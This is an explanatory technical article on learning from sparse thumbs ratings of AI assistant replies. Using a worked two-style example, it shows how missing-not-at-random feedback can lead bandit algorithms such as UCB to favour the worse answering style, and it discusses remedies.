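# Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down when silent users differ: missing data and regret in deployed AI assistants

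## What a feedback log records and what it leaves out

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude put rating buttons next to their replies, usually a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Companies use the ratings to train later versions and to judge whether users like a new version more than the old one. But few users click the buttons. Most keep their opinion of a reply to themselves, so anyone learning from the ratings must make assumptions about the people who didn't give one.

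Two older fields bear on that assumption. Statisticians have studied missing data since the 1970s, particularly the question of when an analyst can safely ignore why some values are missing. Research on bandit problems is older still. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a result only for the option it picked. A deployed assistant involves both missing data and a bandit problem. If silent users differ in satisfaction from those who rate, the operator can choose the worse way of answering and then use it in every later conversation.

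### One row of the log

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies users would give a heart. Each training example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 if the user gave the reply a heart or 0 if not. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand.

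Han and colleagues first define 0 as negative feedback, but when they build the dataset they assign 0 to every reply without a heart. A 0 can therefore come from a user who disliked the reply, one who liked it but never found the heart (it takes a long press on the message), or one who had already put the phone away. Because the file has no empty cells, someone who didn't know the interface would not suspect that anything was missing.

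Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at least separate dislike from silence. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) represents such a log as three columns: the interaction, a flag R that equals 1 if the user rated it, and the direction of the rating, which exists only where R = 1. The paper also defines satisfaction, Y, which no log contains. Y equals 1 if the user would call the reply good if they answered when asked, and 0 otherwise. The satisfied rate, q, is the share of all replies of one kind for which Y = 1. An operator wants to know q but has only the share of thumbs-up among the ratings.

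The interface also limits which ratings users can give. OpenAI describes a setting that adds a thumbs-down button to replies in its Playground, a page where developers try out models. If that is the only button, the log cannot contain positive ratings. On compar:IA, the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, users can react to single messages or vote between two models after a whole conversation. Mozilla Data Collective lists more than 379,000 conversations from the site, 127,000 votes and 78,000 reactions, in separate files. The votes come from conversations in which the user did not react to individual messages, so an analyst who opened only the votes file would assume that users who had reacted gave no feedback.

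### Silence, refusals and discarded records

An answer can lack a rating for three reasons, and they leave different traces.

Silence means that the user received a reply and did not rate it. The user still had some level of satisfaction with the reply, but the log doesn't record it. The log does keep a row for each unrated reply, so an analyst can count these replies and look at what they have in common.

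When an assistant refuses a request, users can rate its decision to decline but not the answer it did not write. Han and colleagues found that their heart model sometimes penalised valid refusals, since users seldom react warmly to them. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a safety filter stops a reply partway, the developer's program receives a stop code but no refusal message, and must remove or rewrite the refused turn before the conversation continues. The code arrives in a technically successful response, as Anthropic notes elsewhere in its documentation, so a search of the log for errors would miss it. Developers can also have another model answer instead, in which case the log may pair the prompt with that model's reply.

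A discarded record is an interaction that the operator removes before training or analysis. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French site, describes a privacy filter that drops conversations with detected personal data before publication. Retention rules discard records on a larger scale. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days when users do not offer them for training, and keeps feedback for five years, according to *Updates to our consumer terms*. It also excludes deleted and incognito chats from future training, according to *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI users can opt out of training, but if they rate one reply, the company may still train on the entire conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For users who opt out, the training data can therefore include rated conversations but no silent ones.

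Discarded conversations are harder to notice than unrated ones because they leave no row in the log. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied Claude conversations over about a year, using those with thumbs ratings because ordinary conversations are not stored that long. Of the 563,612 rated interactions, 79.8% had a thumbs-up, but that figure describes only people who rate, and Sharma and colleagues warn that this group is self-selected. The data also don't show how large the group was, because every month except a partial last one contributes about 42,857 interactions, which looks like a fixed monthly sample. Training sets can also misrepresent how often users give feedback. Han and colleagues raised hearts to 10% of their million examples, a hundred times the share in real traffic.

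### What "missing at random" means

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made values missing and analyze only the observed ones. His central condition was that the data be "missing at random", meaning that, given the observed values, the probability of the particular pattern of gaps that occurred does not depend on the missing values. Statisticians now usually distinguish three cases.

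Ratings are missing completely at random (MCAR) if their absence is unrelated to satisfaction and to everything recorded. For example, a logging fault might erase every tenth click, regardless of who clicked. This reduces the counts by a tenth but leaves the percentages unchanged. Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a power outage in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*. But if the fault affected only the servers running one version of the assistant, the gaps would depend on the version, which is recorded, so they would no longer be MCAR.

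Ratings are missing at random (MAR) if, among conversations with the same recorded facts, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. Suppose coders rate less often than other users because they have moved on to their editor, but a pleased coder is as likely to rate as an annoyed one. If the log records which conversations are about code, the ratings are MAR.

Ratings are missing not at random (MNAR) if, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether a rating is missing still depends on satisfaction. Disappointed users who close the window without clicking produce this pattern. Mahrooghi and colleagues describe it for a site that recommends articles. Readers who find an article irrelevant leave without giving feedback, so the site overrates what it recommends. Dissatisfied users may instead be more likely to rate, and Morandi and Viswanathan assume that people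 rate mostly when something broke.

With X for the recorded facts, including which kind of reply the user got, the three cases are short to write down:

- MCAR: P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1)
- MAR: P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X)
- MNAR: P(R = 1 | Y, X) still changes with Y.

Writers do not all use these terms in the same way. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's 1976 paper does not mention MCAR and instead describes data as "observed at random". They also found that MAR has two meanings. Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, while most later writers use a stronger version that must hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, call the stronger version "missing always at random" and add that neither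 version is, in general, a statement about conditional independence. The stronger version does reduce to the MAR equation above for a log with independent rows in which only the rating can be missing. A learner that keeps collecting ratings needs this version, because the condition must also hold for ratings that will be missing in the future.

### Two answer styles

An invented example makes the danger concrete. An assistant can answer in style A or style B. Style A satisfies 70% of users and style B 60%, so A is better. The two styles also differ in who bothers to rate. Write r1 for the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating and r0 for the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Everyone who rates is honest: satisfied users click thumbs-up, dissatisfied users thumbs-down. For a million replies in each style:

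| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied rate, q | 70% | 60% |
| Satisfied users who rate, r1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Dissatisfied users who rate, r0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Thumbs-up | 14,000 | 24,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| Silent replies | 971,000 | 968,000 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of ratings | 48% | 75% |

Each count is the number of users in a group multiplied by the share who leave a rating. For style A, 2% of the 700,000 satisfied users and 5% of the 300,000 dissatisfied users do so. The arithmetic depends on the response ratio κ = r0/r1, which is 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B, but not on why the ratios differ. One possible reason is that A is blunt, so its failures annoy users into rating, while B is warm, so pleased users rate and disappointed ones leave without rating.

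On these figures the worse style, B, scores better on every obvious summary. It has a higher share of thumbs-up among ratings, more thumbs-up per reply (counting silence as zero) and fewer thumbs-down per reply. More data would not help. With 29,000 ratings for A, the sampling error on its 48% thumbs-up share is already around a third of a percentage point, so an analyst would report a narrow interval around the wrong number.

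The analyst cannot find the mistake from these counts alone. Suppose instead that 48% of A's users and 75% of B's were satisfied, and that within each style satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, at 2.9% for A and 3.2% for B. To within rounding, the log would hold the same 14,000, 15,000, 24,000 and 8,000 clicks, but B really would be the better style. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. Here, neither the satisfied rates nor which style is better can be identified.

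### The same log with one more column

Whether feedback is missing at random (MAR) depends on what the analyst has held fixed, not only on the users, so the same clicks can be missing not at random (MNAR) in a log that records little and MAR in one that records more. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often on soft surfaces. The missing weights are MAR if the analyst knows which surface each object was on and can assume that nothing else affects whether the scale fails.

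Style A provides a numerical example of the same thing. Suppose 600,000 of its million replies went to coders and 400,000 to everyone else. The coders were satisfied 90% of the time and rated 0.8% of replies, while the others were satisfied 40% of the time and rated 6.05%. In both groups, satisfaction did not affect whether people rated a reply. The coders would then leave 4,320 thumbs-up and 480 thumbs-down, and the others would leave 9,680 and 14,520. The totals are 14,000 thumbs-up and 15,000 thumbs-down, the same as in the table.

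Without a topic column, dissatisfied users of style A rate two and a half times as often as satisfied ones, so the ratings are MNAR. With the column they are MAR, because within each group satisfaction is unrelated to whether a user rates. The analyst can then estimate satisfaction at 90% for the coders and 40% for the others, weight these by each group's share of replies, and get the true figure of 70%. Pooling all the thumbs without this weighting still gives 48%, even if the log records the topic.

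Morandi and Viswanathan describe feedback on assistants as missing not at random (MNAR) overall. They group conversations into topics by text similarity and first assume that, within a topic, whether a user leaves a rating is unrelated to quality. They call this assumption strong, and their preferred model relaxes it. Their caution is justified, because annoyed users may rate more often than contented ones even when both are coding, and recording the topic would not correct for that.

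An analyst can control only for what the operator kept. Users' rating habits would be useful to know, since some people rate constantly and others never do. But according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates feedback from the user's identity before using it and does not combine it with that user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it also removes a variable that might have made the missing ratings MAR rather than MNAR. Controlling for extra variables can also introduce bias. For example, whether the user wrote again after the reply may depend both on satisfaction and on having stopped to rate, so controlling for it can create an association between the two where none existed.

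### What choosing the worse style costs

A misleading log does more damage when a learner acts on it than when an analyst only reads it. A bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, is a learner that picks one of several options in each round and sees feedback only on that option. Here the options are the two styles, each reply is one round, and the reward is a satisfied user.

Regret is the total reward lost by not picking the best option every time. Mahrooghi and colleagues write it as the best option's average reward times the number of rounds, minus the sum of the average rewards of the options actually picked. In the example, style A is the best option, so each reply in style B loses 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 satisfied users on average. A learner that always answers in style B therefore loses 100,000 satisfied users per million replies.

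Some regret is unavoidable, since a learner has to try B to find out that it is worse. A learner that tried B 50,000 times and then stayed with A would lose 5,000 satisfied users and none afterwards. Regret is linear when the learner never settles on the best option, so the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens to a learner that treats the thumbs as an accurate measure of satisfaction. It would lose 100,000 satisfied users after a million replies in style B, and a million after ten million. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that standard bandit algorithms can have linear regret in this way.

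Its operator would see none of this in the ratings. Suppose the assistant starts by using each style for half of its replies. Then 62% of the ratings are positive, and 65% of users are satisfied. As the learner moves all traffic to style B, the share of positive ratings rises to 75%, while the share of satisfied users falls to 60%.

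## Regret when ratings are missing: what the bandit theorems prove

An operator who takes the ratings at face value picks style B. A learner that adapts its choices as ratings arrive might do better if it explored more, waited longer or followed a cleverer rule. Researchers have proved that whether this can work depends on why ratings are missing, and that for some reasons no rule works.

### How the upper-confidence-bound rule chooses

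Most of these theorems concern a rule called upper confidence bound, or UCB, which adds a bonus to each option's estimated reward. The bonus is larger when the estimate is less certain. *Sequential Decision Problems with Missing Feedback* (Palomba, 2025) explains that UCB picks an option either because its estimated reward is high or because the estimate is still noisy. This helps the learner avoid dropping a good option after a few unlucky results, which could happen if it always picked the option with the best average so far. It also avoids wasting rounds on bad options, as a learner would if it kept trying everything.

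For the two answer styles, with a thumbs-up worth 1 and a thumbs-down worth 0, the rule goes like this:

1. Use each style once.
2. For each style, average the ratings so far.
3. Add a bonus of √(2 ln T / N), where T is the total number of replies planned, ln is the natural logarithm and N is the number of ratings the style has received.
4. Answer the next user in the style with the higher total, record the rating if one comes, and return to step 2.

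Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) use this bonus in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*. If every user rated, the bonus would be large enough that a style's total would almost never fall below its true satisfied rate.

Suppose the operator plans a million replies. Style A has 100 ratings, 70 of them positive, and style B has 25, 15 of them positive. Adding UCB's bonus to each average gives 0.70 + 0.53 = 1.23 for A and 0.60 + 1.05 = 1.65 for B, so UCB picks B despite its lower average. Once B also has 100 ratings, 60 of them positive, its total falls to 1.13 and UCB switches back to A. As A collects more ratings, its bonus shrinks too, so UCB still tries B occasionally, but less and less often.

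When a user doesn't rate a reply, none of UCB's totals change, so it repeats the same style until somebody rates it. This takes about 33 replies on average if 3% of users rate.

### Silence unrelated to satisfaction

Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcomes*, the published version of the bandit paper discussed earlier, analyse how the reason for missing feedback changes the regret a learner can achieve. In the mildest case, MCAR, each rating arrives with the same probability γ. They prove that regret is then of order √(nT/γ), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of options and T is the number of replies. When traffic grows fourfold, this regret only doubles, so the loss per reply shrinks towards zero and the learner finds the best option.

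Missing ratings slow learning, though. If only a fraction γ of users rate, the regret bound grows by a factor of √(1/γ). That factor is about 6 if 3% of users rate and about 32 if 0.1% do, which is roughly the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts.

A 3% rating rate leaves the learner with 33 times fewer ratings but raises the bound only about 6-fold. The bound grows with the square root of 1/γ because it covers the worst possible gap between the options. If A beats B by Δ, the learner needs roughly ln T/Δ² ratings of B to detect the difference. Collecting them takes ln T/(γΔ²) replies, each of which loses Δ, so the total loss is about ln T/(γΔ). This amount grows as the gap shrinks, but the learner can't lose more than ΔT, the loss from using B throughout. The loss is largest when the two amounts are equal, at Δ = √(ln T/(γT)), where it is √(T ln T/γ).

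When the gap is fixed and there is enough traffic, missing ratings multiply regret by the full factor of 1/γ. Lancewicki and colleagues obtain this factor for what they call "packet loss", where each reward arrives immediately with probability p and otherwise never arrives. Their bound is the ordinary regret divided by p, up to constants, so a 3% rating rate multiplies the ordinary regret by about 33. An operator comparing two styles should expect a factor closer to 33 than to 6, unless there is too little traffic.

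The table shows roughly what UCB would do with styles A and B over a million replies, using averages in place of random counts. In the first three rows, satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often. The last row uses the example's rating probabilities, which differ between the two groups.

| Who rates | Replies in style B | Satisfied users lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,500 | 250 |
| 3%, regardless of satisfaction | 53,500 | 5,350 |
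| 0.1%, regardless of satisfaction | 307,500 | 30,750 |
| As in the example (2.9% for A, 3.2% for B) | 989,200 | 98,900 |

At 0.1% the learner gets only 1,000 ratings and has barely begun to favour A by the end of the million replies. Even so, it loses less than a third as much as the learner in the last row, which gets about thirty times as many ratings. With ten million replies instead of one million, the loss in the second row rises from 5,350 to about 8,800. The loss in the last row rises tenfold, to more than 998,000, because UCB tries style A only about 3,600 more times in the extra nine million replies.

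Palomba also proves that UCB has near-optimal regret when missingness is independent of reward size within each option, even if the learner sees some options' rewards more often than others'. This version of UCB uses a wider bonus than the one above, so its guarantee worsens by a factor of 1/γ instead of √(1/γ). An operator who copied that bonus would explore the worse style for longer than necessary.

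Late ratings are a separate problem. If every rating arrives d rounds late, UCB can keep choosing one option for up to d rounds before it receives the ratings that would make it switch. Lancewicki and colleagues construct a problem with K options in which UCB's extra regret is proportional to Kd. Successive elimination adds regret of only about d. It rotates through the remaining options and drops one as soon as its upper confidence bound falls below another's lower bound. The difference is small for two styles, but an operator who tests fifty prompts at once and processes ratings overnight would notice it.

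### Silence that a recorded fact explains

The last row of the table need not be hopeless. Whether a learner can recover from it depends on what else the log contains.

The split of style A's users into coders and others made its ratings MAR. Style B can have a similar split. Suppose that under B the coders are satisfied 80% of the time and rate 4.8% of replies, while the others are satisfied 30% of the time and rate 0.8%. For a million replies in each style, 600,000 of them to coders, the log would hold these ratings:

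| | Coders, style A | Coders, style B | Others, style A | Others, style B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied rate | 90% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Share who rate | 0.8% | 4.8% | 6.05% | 0.8% |
| Thumbs-up | 4,320 | 23,040 | 9,680 | 960 |
| Thumbs-down | 480 | 5,760 | 14,520 | 2,240 |

Style A is ten points better for both groups. The totals for each style haven't changed, so a learner that adds up the thumbs still ranks B well above A. It makes this mistake because A's ratings come mostly from the group that is hard to please, while B's come mostly from the coders.

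A learner that uses the topic can correct for this with the same weighting as before. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that regret returns to order √T when the learner uses a covariate, the statistical term for a recorded fact such as the topic. The corrected estimate is still fairly precise here. After a million replies in each style, the standard error of the estimated difference would be about half a percentage point.

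The same paper also proves that any learner that ignores the covariate can suffer linear regret. The proof constructs two problems, each with two options, that look identical to such a learner. In the example, one such problem is the table above, and the other is the alternative described earlier, in which the thumbs measure satisfaction accurately. Both problems are MAR. A is better in one and B in the other, but a learner that sees only the totals can't distinguish them.

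In Palomba's simulation, missing rewards make the worse of two options look better. A learner chooses between options with true average rewards of 0.5 and 1 for 5,000 rounds. It sees the reward 25% of the time for the worse option and 90% of the time for the better one. A recorded covariate raises both the reward and the chance that the learner sees it, so high rewards are over-represented among the visible ones, and far more so for the worse option because most of its rewards are missing. The visible rewards average 1.16 for the worse option and 1.08 for the better one.

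After 5,000 rounds, UCB picks the better option about a quarter of the time. Palomba expects that share to fall towards zero, and the decline is slow only because 1.16 and 1.08 are so close. Palomba's alternative, a doubly robust version of UCB, combines a model of the reward with a model of who gives feedback, and works if either model is correct. It soon picks the better option nearly every time, and its regret grows only logarithmically.

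The simulation favors the alternative in several ways. The learner fits both models on a separate sample, according to *Supplemental Appendix for “Sequential Decision Problems with Missing Feedback”* (Palomba, 2025). Both models have the same form as the process that generated the data, so neither was misspecified. Feedback is also plentiful compared with thumbs on an assistant. Palomba's regret bound for the doubly robust version grows with one over the smallest chance of seeing a reward. At 25%, that factor is 4, but for the groups described above, which rate 0.8% of replies, it is 125.

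The paper's terms can also mislead readers who know Rubin's. Palomba calls the third simulated scenario "reward-dependent" missingness, but the theorem assumes that missingness does not depend on the reward once the covariates are held fixed, which Rubin would call MAR. Palomba's abstract uses "missing at random" for the easier case, in which a reward and its absence are unrelated even without covariates. The doubly robust learner's success is therefore no evidence that a learner works when users stay silent because they are dissatisfied.

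One of Palomba's examples shows how easy it is to confuse the two cases. The first option's reward ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, but the learner sees only rewards below one half, which average 0.25. The second option's reward averages 0.375, and a coin flip decides whether the learner sees it. UCB settles on the second option and loses an average of 0.125 per round. Palomba offers the doubly robust learner as the remedy. But the theorem behind that learner requires reward and visibility to be unrelated among rounds with the same covariates, with some chance of visibility in every such group. The learner never sees a reward above one half from the first option, so no covariates could meet both conditions. The example is therefore MNAR, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

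### Two worlds with the same log

If the recorded data don't explain the link between satisfaction and silence, the ratings are missing not at random (MNAR). Mahrooghi and colleagues' argument about ignored covariates then applies to every learner, because none has the data to correct for that link. The example with two answer styles is enough to prove this.

World 1 is the example as it stands. In World 2, the satisfaction rates are swapped, so A has 60% and B has 70%, and users have different rating habits. Each rating probability in World 2 is the share of replies that get that kind of thumb divided by the new share of users who would give it if they rated. For example, style A gets a thumbs-up on 1.4% of replies, so if 60% of its users are satisfied, 0.014/0.6 = 2.33% of those satisfied users must rate.

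| | A, World 1 | A, World 2 | B, World 1 | B, World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied rate, q | 70% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Satisfied users who rate, r1 | 0.02 | 0.0233 | 0.04 | 0.0343 |
| Dissatisfied users who rate, r0 | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.02 | 0.0267 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Chance of a thumbs-down | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Chance of silence | 97.1% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

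Any algorithm that receives only these ratings and silences makes each choice with the same probabilities in both worlds, whether it is UCB, a rule that explores at random, or one that counts every silence as a thumbs-down. This is true of its first choice because it has no data yet. Whichever style it uses, the probabilities of a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and silence are the same in both worlds. Its second choice depends only on the first choice, the feedback that followed, and perhaps the algorithm's own randomness, so that choice also has the same probabilities in both worlds. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

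Let m be the average number of times the algorithm uses style B in T rounds. By the argument above, m is the same in both worlds. In World 1, each reply in style B loses 0.10 satisfied users on average, so regret is 0.10m. In World 2, each reply in style A loses 0.10, so regret is 0.10(T − m). The two regrets add up to 0.10T, so at least one of them is 0.05T or more. Over a million replies, that is at least 50,000 fewer satisfied users.

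Ignoring the ratings and flipping a coin for every reply gives regret of exactly 0.05T in both worlds. So no algorithm that learns from these ratings alone can be guaranteed to have lower regret than the coin across both worlds. UCB does much worse than the coin in World 1, where it loses about 98,900 satisfied users per million replies, and much better in World 2, where it loses about 1,080. Whether to trust UCB depends on which world the operator thinks is the real one, and judging that requires information from outside the log.

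World 2 is plausible. Its response ratios, κ, are 1.6 for A and 0.78 for B, which are closer to 1 than World 1's ratios of 2.5 and 0.5. An analyst who thought that satisfied and dissatisfied users probably rate at similar rates would find World 2 more believable and choose B. That assumption is reasonable, but if World 1 is the true one, choosing B leaves an average of one fewer satisfied user per ten replies than choosing A.

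Ordinary bandit problems also have a minimum regret, and the usual proof also compares two worlds. What the learner sees differs slightly between those worlds, so it can tell them apart with enough data, which is why the minimum grows only with √T. Palomba's version, for example, is √(T(K − 1))/(16√e) for K options whose rewards follow a normal distribution with a variance of one. With two options and a million rounds, that is about 38 units of reward. In the proof for missing ratings, the learner sees the same thing in both worlds, so the minimum grows in proportion to T.

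### How much silence a learner can absorb

The impossibility depends on how many users stay silent. If one user in a thousand didn't rate, their opinions could change the share of satisfied users by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to reverse a ten-point difference. Lancewicki and colleagues work out the limit in a paper on delayed feedback.

Lancewicki and colleagues let the delay before feedback arrives depend on the reward. In online advertising, the learner sees a click immediately but can confirm that a user didn't click only after the user leaves the site. Until then, the observed click rate is higher than the true one. They note that the bias can run in opposite directions for different options, making the best option look worse than another. Styles A and B have this problem because A's satisfied users and B's dissatisfied users tend to stay silent, which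 amounts to a delay that never ends.

Their algorithm is a form of successive elimination with wider confidence intervals. Besides the usual sampling error, the intervals allow for the possible bias from feedback that hasn't arrived. The algorithm drops an option only when the feedback still to come couldn't plausibly save it. Its regret is at most of the order of

ordinary regret + log(K) × d(1 − Δ/4),

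where K is the number of options, Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other, and d(x) is the number of rounds after which a share x of the feedback has arrived. Lancewicki and colleagues also prove a lower bound that nearly matches this, so a cleverer algorithm would not gain much.

For the two answer styles, Δ is 0.10, and the second term is the time it takes for 97.5% of the feedback to arrive. Because 97% of users never rate, this term is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, as the two-worlds proof implies. If users instead answered a survey within a week, the term might be a few days' worth of replies, and the learner would continue as normal after that delay.

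The 97.5% comes partly from the constants in the algorithm. A direct calculation gives a somewhat lower threshold. Suppose a share f of each style's users stays silent regardless of satisfaction, but the analyst doesn't know this and allows for the worst. If all of A's silent users were dissatisfied, its satisfied rate would be 0.7(1 − f). If all of B's were satisfied, its rate would be 0.6(1 − f) + f. A's rate is higher only when f is below about 9%. So even with unlimited data, proving that A is better from ratings alone would require more than 90% of users to rate. Under MCAR, a 3% rating rate was enough because the other 97% were assumed to be satisfied as often as the users who rated.

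With a log of hearts, such as Meta's, a learner can't tell a bad result from a missing one. According to Lancewicki and colleagues, earlier work by Vernade and others on this problem with delayed feedback assumed that the learner knew the whole distribution of delays. For an assistant, the equivalent would be knowing what share of satisfied users ever give a heart, which the log doesn't show.

### What a shadow variable adds

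Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that order-√T regret is possible even under MNAR if the log contains the right extra column. They need a shadow variable, which is a recorded fact that is related to satisfaction but does not itself affect whether the user rates, given satisfaction. For a coding assistant, an automatic test of whether the code in a reply runs might qualify. Working code makes users more satisfied, and among equally satisfied users the test result might have no further influence on who clicks a thumb. (It might have some. A user whose code fails could be too busy fixing it to rate anything.)

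The shadow variable splits the replies into groups that differ in satisfaction but not in rating habits. Each group's thumbs give one equation in the same two unknowns, r1 and r0, so two groups are enough to solve for both. In the two-worlds proof, the analyst had only one equation per style, and many pairs of r1 and r0 could satisfy it.

Two further conditions ensure that the equations have a usable solution. The first, completeness, means that the shadow variable is related to satisfaction strongly enough, and in enough different ways, that only one set of rating probabilities fits the data. With thumbs, two groups with different satisfaction rates are enough. Five-star ratings have five unknown probabilities, so the shadow variable would need at least five values. The second condition is a limit on the condition number, which measures how much solving the equations magnifies small errors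 in the data. Without that limit, there is no upper bound on the number of ratings a learner may need.

The precision of the estimate depends on how well the code test predicts satisfaction. Suppose the test divides style A's million replies into two equal halves, with satisfied rates of 90% and 50%. Solving for the rating probabilities would then recover the true average of 70% with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the halves instead had rates of 71% and 69%, the standard error would be about 13 points, which is larger than the difference between the styles. The log would still hold 29,000 ratings and the test would still meet the definition of a shadow variable, but the operator would need more than 400 times as many replies to bring the standard error back to 0.6 points.

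Under these conditions, Mahrooghi and colleagues' regret bound is again of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Its multiplier grows as the smallest rating probability, γ_min (0.02 in the example), falls. If every rating probability were ten times lower, the standard error with the good code test would rise from 0.6 points to about 2. In their simulations, with both MAR and MNAR ratings, learners that account for the missingness perform much better.

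An operator can't use the theorem to check whether a particular column really is a shadow variable, and with thumbs and only two groups, they usually can't check it from the log either. Two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so the operator would notice a problem only if the solution included an impossible value, such as a rating probability below zero. A third group would provide a check, because the same r1 and r0 would have to satisfy all three equations.

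## Working out whether silence changes which answer is chosen

The two-worlds proof covers the worst case. It shows that no learner is guaranteed low regret when satisfaction affects who rates, but some logs of this kind still lead to the right style. Whether a log ranks the styles correctly depends on how two ratios compare, and an operator who roughly knows users' rating habits can compare them by hand.

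### The odds rule

Suppose n users get replies in one style. Of these, n·q are satisfied, and a share r1 of them click thumbs-up. The other n(1 − q) are dissatisfied, and a share r0 of them click thumbs-down. Dividing one count by the other gives

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = q·r1 / ((1 − q)·r0) = [q / (1 − q)] / κ.

The odds of satisfaction, q/(1 − q), are the number of satisfied users for each dissatisfied one. So among rated replies, the odds of a thumbs-up equal the true odds of satisfaction divided by κ. For style A, the true odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and κ is 2.5, so the odds of a thumbs-up are 0.93, which is a thumbs-up share of 48%. For style B, the true odds are 1.5 and κ is 0.5, so the odds of a thumbs-up are 3, which is a share of 75%.

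The same rule gives κ when the error is known. In a simulation by Morandi and Viswanathan, 62% of replies were good but only 26% of the ratings were positive, so κ was about 4.7. They also cite a deployed product where quality was 34% based on the raw ratings but an estimated 83% after correction. If that estimate is right, dissatisfied users there were more than nine times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

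If κ were 2.5 for both styles, style A would still show 48%, and B would show 37.5%. Both figures are about 22 points too low, but A still comes first, because dividing two odds by the same number can't change which is larger. If B's users also had A's rating probabilities, 0.02 when satisfied and 0.05 when dissatisfied, UCB would use style B for about 44,000 of a million replies and lose about 4,400 satisfied users, compared with 98,900 in the original example. The learner finds the better style even though the ratings are missing not at random (MNAR), with dissatisfied users rating more often, so MNAR alone is not enough to cause linear regret.

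Epidemiologists have long relied on the same cancellation. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) collects older results showing that an analyst who drops every incomplete record can often still estimate an odds ratio without bias. For the two styles, the odds ratio is 2.33/1.5 = 1.56, and the ratings reproduce it exactly when κ is the same for both. But the ten-point gap between the styles appears as 11 points when κ is 2.5 and as 6 points when κ is 10, so an operator could trust the order of the styles but not the size of the improvement.

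### When the ranking flips

Style A has the higher thumbs-up share as long as

κ for A / κ for B < true odds for A / true odds for B.

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.56 and the left-hand side is 2.5/0.5 = 5, so B wins easily. The left-hand side is the ratio of dissatisfied users' rating rate to satisfied users' rating rate for A, divided by the same ratio for B. A would have won if it had been only 1.5.

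The margin gets smaller as the true difference between A and B gets smaller. If A satisfied 61% of users and B 60%, the threshold would be 1.04, and a 5% difference in κ would reverse the ranking. Companies comparing two versions of a mature product often look for gains of about one percentage point.

Medical data provide examples of both outcomes. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* uses data on people who agreed to have their records linked and on people who refused. It reports an odds ratio of 0.76 between smoking and a bowel examination among those who agreed and 0.69 for everyone, so selection changed the ratio by only a tenth. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* concerns an osteoarthritis screening trial in which 12.3% of eligible patients in the screening arm and 16.0% in the control arm took part to the end. Among participants,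 the odds of high pain were 1.39 times as high with screening. But if patients with high pain had taken part equally often in both arms, at the control arm's rate, the true ratio would be about 0.91, and screening would look slightly helpful instead of harmful.

An operator doesn't know the true odds, so can't calculate the 1.56, but can calculate the odds of a thumbs-up from the log. These are 3 for B and 0.93 for A, a ratio of 3.2, so B is the better style unless A's κ is more than 3.2 times B's. In the example it is 5 times as large, so A is better. But an operator who was confident that the two values of κ differed by less than a factor of three could safely choose B.

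Morandi and Viswanathan's preferred model assumes that κ in a given topic is typically 2.5, with about two-thirds of topics between 1.4 and 4.6. If κ for styles A and B varied independently in the same way, A's would exceed B's by more than a factor of 1.56 about 30% of the time, and by more than a factor of 5 about 3% of the time. Reversals would therefore be common, although differences as large as the example's would be unusual. This calculation probably overstates the risk, because two styles of one assistant share the same users and buttons, while two topics may not.

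### Whether κ belongs to the button or to the reply

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that rating habits are a property of the feedback channel, not of the system under test, so an operator can measure them once and reuse the figures for later versions until the interface changes. If κ stayed the same between versions, comparing their thumbs-up shares would always rank them correctly, and most of the danger described so far would disappear.

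There is a good reason to doubt it. Satisfaction here is a yes or a no, but users have stronger and weaker feelings, and the strongest ones may prompt most of the clicks. Suppose every user has the same habits whichever style they get:

| How the user feels | Chance of rating | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted | 5% | 17.5% | 45% |
| Content | 1% | 52.5% | 15% |
| Let down | 1% | 6% | 32% |
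| Furious | 6% | 24% | 8% |

If the first two rows count as satisfied, A satisfies 70% of users and B 60%. As in the example, the average probability of rating is 0.02 for satisfied users and 0.05 for dissatisfied users with A, and 0.04 and 0.02 with B. The values of κ differ by a factor of 5 because B produces more delight and less fury, even though the button is the same and nobody's habits have changed.

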